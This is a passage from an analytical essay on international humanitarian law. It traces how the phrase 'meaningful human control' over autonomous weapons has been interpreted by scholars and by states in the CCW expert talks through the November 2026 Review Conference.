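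A separate problem is how to count attacks. Suppose the radars are eight kilometres apart and the munitions find them an hour apart. Article 51 forbids treating clearly separate military targets as one when bombarding a town or a similar concentration of civilians. The area was empty farmland at launch, so the commander could plausibly judge all three strikes together. Roff and Moyes want a fresh human judgement for each attack, but they leave open whether these strikes are one attack or three. Their requirement would change the commander's duties only if states defined "attack" more narrowly.

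Other proposals would restrict the mission further. Amoroso and Tamburrini's default would require a person to choose each radar, unless states had agreed on an exception for such missions. Shany and Shereshevsky would object to munitions without a link even if no refugees came, because nobody could decide at the last moment to spare the radar crews. In a working paper for the August 2026 talks, the ICRC proposed allowing autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature (ICRC, 2026), which air-defence radars are. But its 2026 advocacy paper also calls for limits on the area and duration of a search, and the mission might exceed those.

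In most versions of the example, then, meaningful human control restates duties the commander already has. It adds a duty if it requires a way to intervene during long searches, regardless of what equipment the army owns, or a new human decision before each strike. The phrase does not establish either duty by itself. States would have to specify these duties, for example by forbidding searches beyond a certain length without a working data link, and they could do that without using the phrase.

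## What states have made of the phrase

By 2016 many governments had endorsed meaningful human control without agreeing on what it required. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, described the disagreement as a trade-off for the support. Three states could endorse the phrase in the same debate while one took it to mean that a person must approve every action of a weapon, another that a supervisor must be able to veto a strike, and a third that careful programming is enough.

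That makes the phrase look political, but Crootof thought its vagueness could also be useful in law. Governments often accept a general principle, such as the right to life, and argue about its content later. Weapons law already contains two such principles, which forbid weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and weapons that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Both are clear in extreme cases and disputed in others. When campaigners argued that anti-personnel landmines were already unlawful because they were indiscriminate, the United States replied that this was not true of mines that deactivate themselves. The prohibition remained law despite this disagreement. Crootof suggested that a ban on weapons nobody can meaningfully control could work the same way, with states settling its content through their weapons reviews.

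She added the condition that human control must never override distinction, proportionality and precautions. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control had proposed in 2014 that a commander must have full awareness of the target area and a means of aborting the attack quickly. Applying this standard to every attack would outlaw many ordinary projectiles. It could also lead a commander to use a piloted bomber when a precision-guided munition would put the crew and civilians at less risk.

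According to the chairman's report on the 2015 expert meeting in Geneva, which Crootof quotes, some participants thought the phrase might be useful as policy but could undermine targeting law if lawyers applied it as a legal criterion. Marauhn's panel had reached a very similar conclusion two months earlier.

### Who controls an air strike?

Merel Ekelhof argued in *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 post on the ICRC's law blog, that the debate focused on the person operating the weapon and neglected how armed forces choose targets. She drew on research that included interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners.

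In her example, an F-16 pilot has orders to attack a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander check the target and estimate the risk to civilians. The pilot flies to the release area, where a computer suggests the best moment to drop the bombs, and presses the switch, probably without seeing the compound. The pilot never gathers intelligence or carries out a legal analysis.

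One could argue that the pilot lacks meaningful human control, or that a good briefing gives the pilot that control. Ekelhof preferred to ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical targeting decisions, and called this form of control "distributed control". She accepted that meaningful human control might still help set a threshold for acceptable conduct if lawyers applied it to the whole process.

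Her example shows that a rule about the operator alone would misdescribe ordinary warfare. The example is less helpful for weapons that search for their own targets. The staff there examined the compound that the bombs would hit, but nobody would have examined the particular object that a loitering munition struck.

### The American objection

The United States has objected to the word "control". In a submission for the UN Secretary-General's 2024 report on autonomous weapons, it argued that focusing on control "would obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges". It said that no fixed level of human judgement suited every context, and that computers might perform some functions better than people. *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), an article by Masoud Zamani, a lecturer at the University of British Columbia, reports both points. It was published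 on the law-of-war site of the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy.

Zamani's own criticism begins with a 2013 paper by the group Article 36. In one place the group asked Britain to commit to control over individual attacks, and in another it used the lack of such control to identify the weapons Britain should not develop. From the start, therefore, the phrase was used both to state a duty and as part of a definition. Zamani also warns that insisting on a remote link can make a weapon less reliable, citing the Russian Uran-9 ground robot, whose remote control often failed in Syria.

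The Secretary-General's report listed what supporters thought control should include, such as the ability to limit a weapon's targets, area and duration, to switch it off, and to exercise judgement "to the extent required by international humanitarian law". Zamani asks whether the last item means only the existing rules or new ones as well. If it means only the existing rules, it adds nothing to them. He concludes that the phrase works better as a framework for designing and reviewing weapons than as a test on the battlefield. That would still be a legal use, though a more modest one than campaigners want.

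### How a phrase becomes law

States can turn a phrase into law by putting it in a treaty, which binds those that join. A rule can also become customary law, which generally binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. This requires a general practice among states and evidence that they follow it because they believe the law requires it. Statements in Geneva can be evidence of that belief, but they do not establish a practice.

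Crootof reports that some commentators already saw a customary rule in 2016, either new or newly recognized, because states had not opposed the principle. The argument was weak even then. Armed forces also keep people in charge of weapons for military reasons, so the practice alone does not show that they feel legally bound. And if states read the phrase in three ways, they agree at most on the loosest reading, which good programming satisfies, so a customary rule based on it would forbid very little.

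On 4 September 2026, hours before the Group of Governmental Experts adopted its final report, Turkey put a long reservation on record. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, its delegate said that references to "control and human judgment" set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it did not want its consent to be read as an admission that the report's rules were customary law. It also wanted to protect autonomous functions that a person has authorised in advance, such as navigation and self-protection, and to avoid any duty to share source code or training data. In its view, the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty.

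Turkey's reservation makes it difficult to infer a customary rule from the experts' consensus. But it also suggests that words about human control are more than rhetoric. Turkey would have had little reason to disclaim legal consequences unless it thought the words might have them.

### The wording in Geneva

The first text that CCW states agreed on this subject, a set of guiding principles, refers to "human-machine interaction" but not to "meaningful human control". The experts drew up the principles in 2018, and the states endorsed an expanded list of eleven in 2019. The principles require people to retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since accountability cannot pass to a machine.

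In 2023 the states asked the experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. According to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, the group's Dutch chair then led the work through successive versions of a "rolling text". The terms for human control kept changing between versions.

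| Date | Words used | What they did in the text |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement" | Helped to define the weapons: those needing only nominal human input counted as autonomous |
| November 2024 | "context-appropriate human control and judgement" | Formed part of a prohibition: states could not use weapons that operated without it |
| December 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Described what is "needed" for compliance with the law, and what states "should" ensure |
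| September 2026, last day of talks | "control and human judgment" | Remained in the text, with Turkey denying that it set a new standard |

None of these formulas contains "meaningful". They seem to combine "control", the campaigners' word, with "judgment", which the United States had preferred since 2014. "Context-appropriate" addresses the American point that no single level suits every situation, and resembles the "contextual application" in Marauhn's last heading.

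Supporters of the original phrase did not all insist on it. Article 36 (2024) treated the July 2024 wording as equivalent to its own. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) called the choice of term less important than an explicit ban on weapons that lack such control. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argued for keeping "meaningful" on the grounds that people can be meaningfully accountable only if they have meaningful control. The other side also compromised. Britain had told the 2014 meeting that it was committed to meaningful human control, but it later spoke in favour of "human involvement", which is weaker because someone can take part in a decision without being able to determine its outcome. Another delegation also preferred "involvement" but said it could accept "control and judgment", according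 to a United Nations transcript.

The placement of the words also mattered. Early in 2025, Article 36 (2025) called the link between human control and compliance with the law central to the whole text. The link was then in the part on existing humanitarian law, but the chair moved it to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair explained that the earlier part dealt only with existing obligations. The move fits Marauhn's probable view that the phrase is not a standard of current law. It is awkward for campaigners who argue that current law already implies human control, although the new wording still described control as necessary for complying with that law.

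The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) was more specific than these labels suggest. It listed measures by which states should ensure human judgement and control:

- A person assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- Those responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
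- The weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention, including through machine learning during use.
- People can deactivate it in time, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- It operates within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

A military lawyer could apply most of this list. In the invented case of the radars on farmland, the army would have to consider limiting the four-hour search and the number of strikes. It would not need a data link, because a munition that destroyed itself at the end of its flight would satisfy the fourth measure. The group Article 36 would probably have considered that too little control, so even the detailed text did not settle the hardest version of the case.

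The text's choice of verbs also limited its effect. Most of its firm prohibitions restated existing law, such as the ban on using weapons whose effects an attacker cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. It used "should" for the measures that spelled out what human control involves.

By July 2026 the draft report had restored some of what campaigners had found missing, such as a requirement that the weapons' operation be predictable and explainable. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep the four detailed measures on human judgement and control and to start negotiating a binding treaty. It also wanted two rules that go beyond existing law and can be stated without the words "meaningful" or "control". The first would limit targets to objects that are military by nature, and the second would ban autonomous weapons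 that target people. The ICRC wanted the ban because it doubted that such weapons could reliably spare soldiers who were wounded or surrendering, and feared that police forces and armed groups would acquire them.

The word order changed again in September. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that people exercise the control. Without that clarification, "human" might have applied only to "judgment".

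The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), called the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but showed that its definition of the weapons also left important questions open. The definition covers weapons and technological components "operating together", where earlier drafts had required them to be functionally integrated. The chair thought the meaning was the same. Sari disagreed, since many parts of a network of sensors and computers might contribute to an attack without being built into any weapon, and states might then have to put all of them through a weapons review. The agreed wording had again left room for disagreement about what it covered. Since this definition does not mention meaningful human control, such vagueness is a product of negotiating by consensus and is not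 peculiar to that phrase.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged that the September report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The decision on negotiations lay with the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, which opened in Geneva on 16 November.

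On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", with five against and nine abstaining. The opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The word "instrument" could cover either a treaty or the voluntary guidelines that Washington and Moscow preferred. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a treaty, according to the title of its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That is a large number for a convention with 128 parties, but it is a campaign's tally and not a vote.

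The United States and Russia argue that existing law is sufficient. Singer and Neugebauer concluded something similar from the 2015 conference in Frankfurt (Oder), but governments may hold this view for different reasons than lawyers do. If the argument succeeds, states that have or want autonomous weapons avoid new limits. The argument may still be right, but it serves political interests, as does the case for a new phrase.

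*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026), a newsletter report by a supporter of a treaty, gives the fullest account of the final days. Most states at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main provisions were all in square brackets, which meant that states had not agreed on them. One heavily qualified sentence now suggested that the new text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". States were now arguing over the lawyers' question, whether existing law is enough, as they negotiated the mandate.

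At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, both were gone from the text. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The talks will continue until 2028, as Stanciuc (2026) also reported in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*. The conference has not decided whether the result will be binding and left it to the experts to recommend an answer, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Since the convention works by consensus, Russia or the United States could still block a binding protocol.

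The ICRC had appealed to the delegates on 18 November, while they were still negotiating, in a statement titled *Autonomous weapons* (2026), whose headline urged governments to protect "meaningful human control" without delay. In its August working paper for the experts, it had asked for "human judgement and control" and specified the measures paragraph by paragraph. The older phrase seems to serve mainly as a public name for the aim, while negotiators argue over its parts in other words. But a United Nations transcript shows that at least one delegation still used "meaningful human control" when discussing tests for these weapons in the experts' last session.

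Løvold concluded that states serious about binding rules would have to pursue them outside the CCW. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could define human control without Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country unless it joined.
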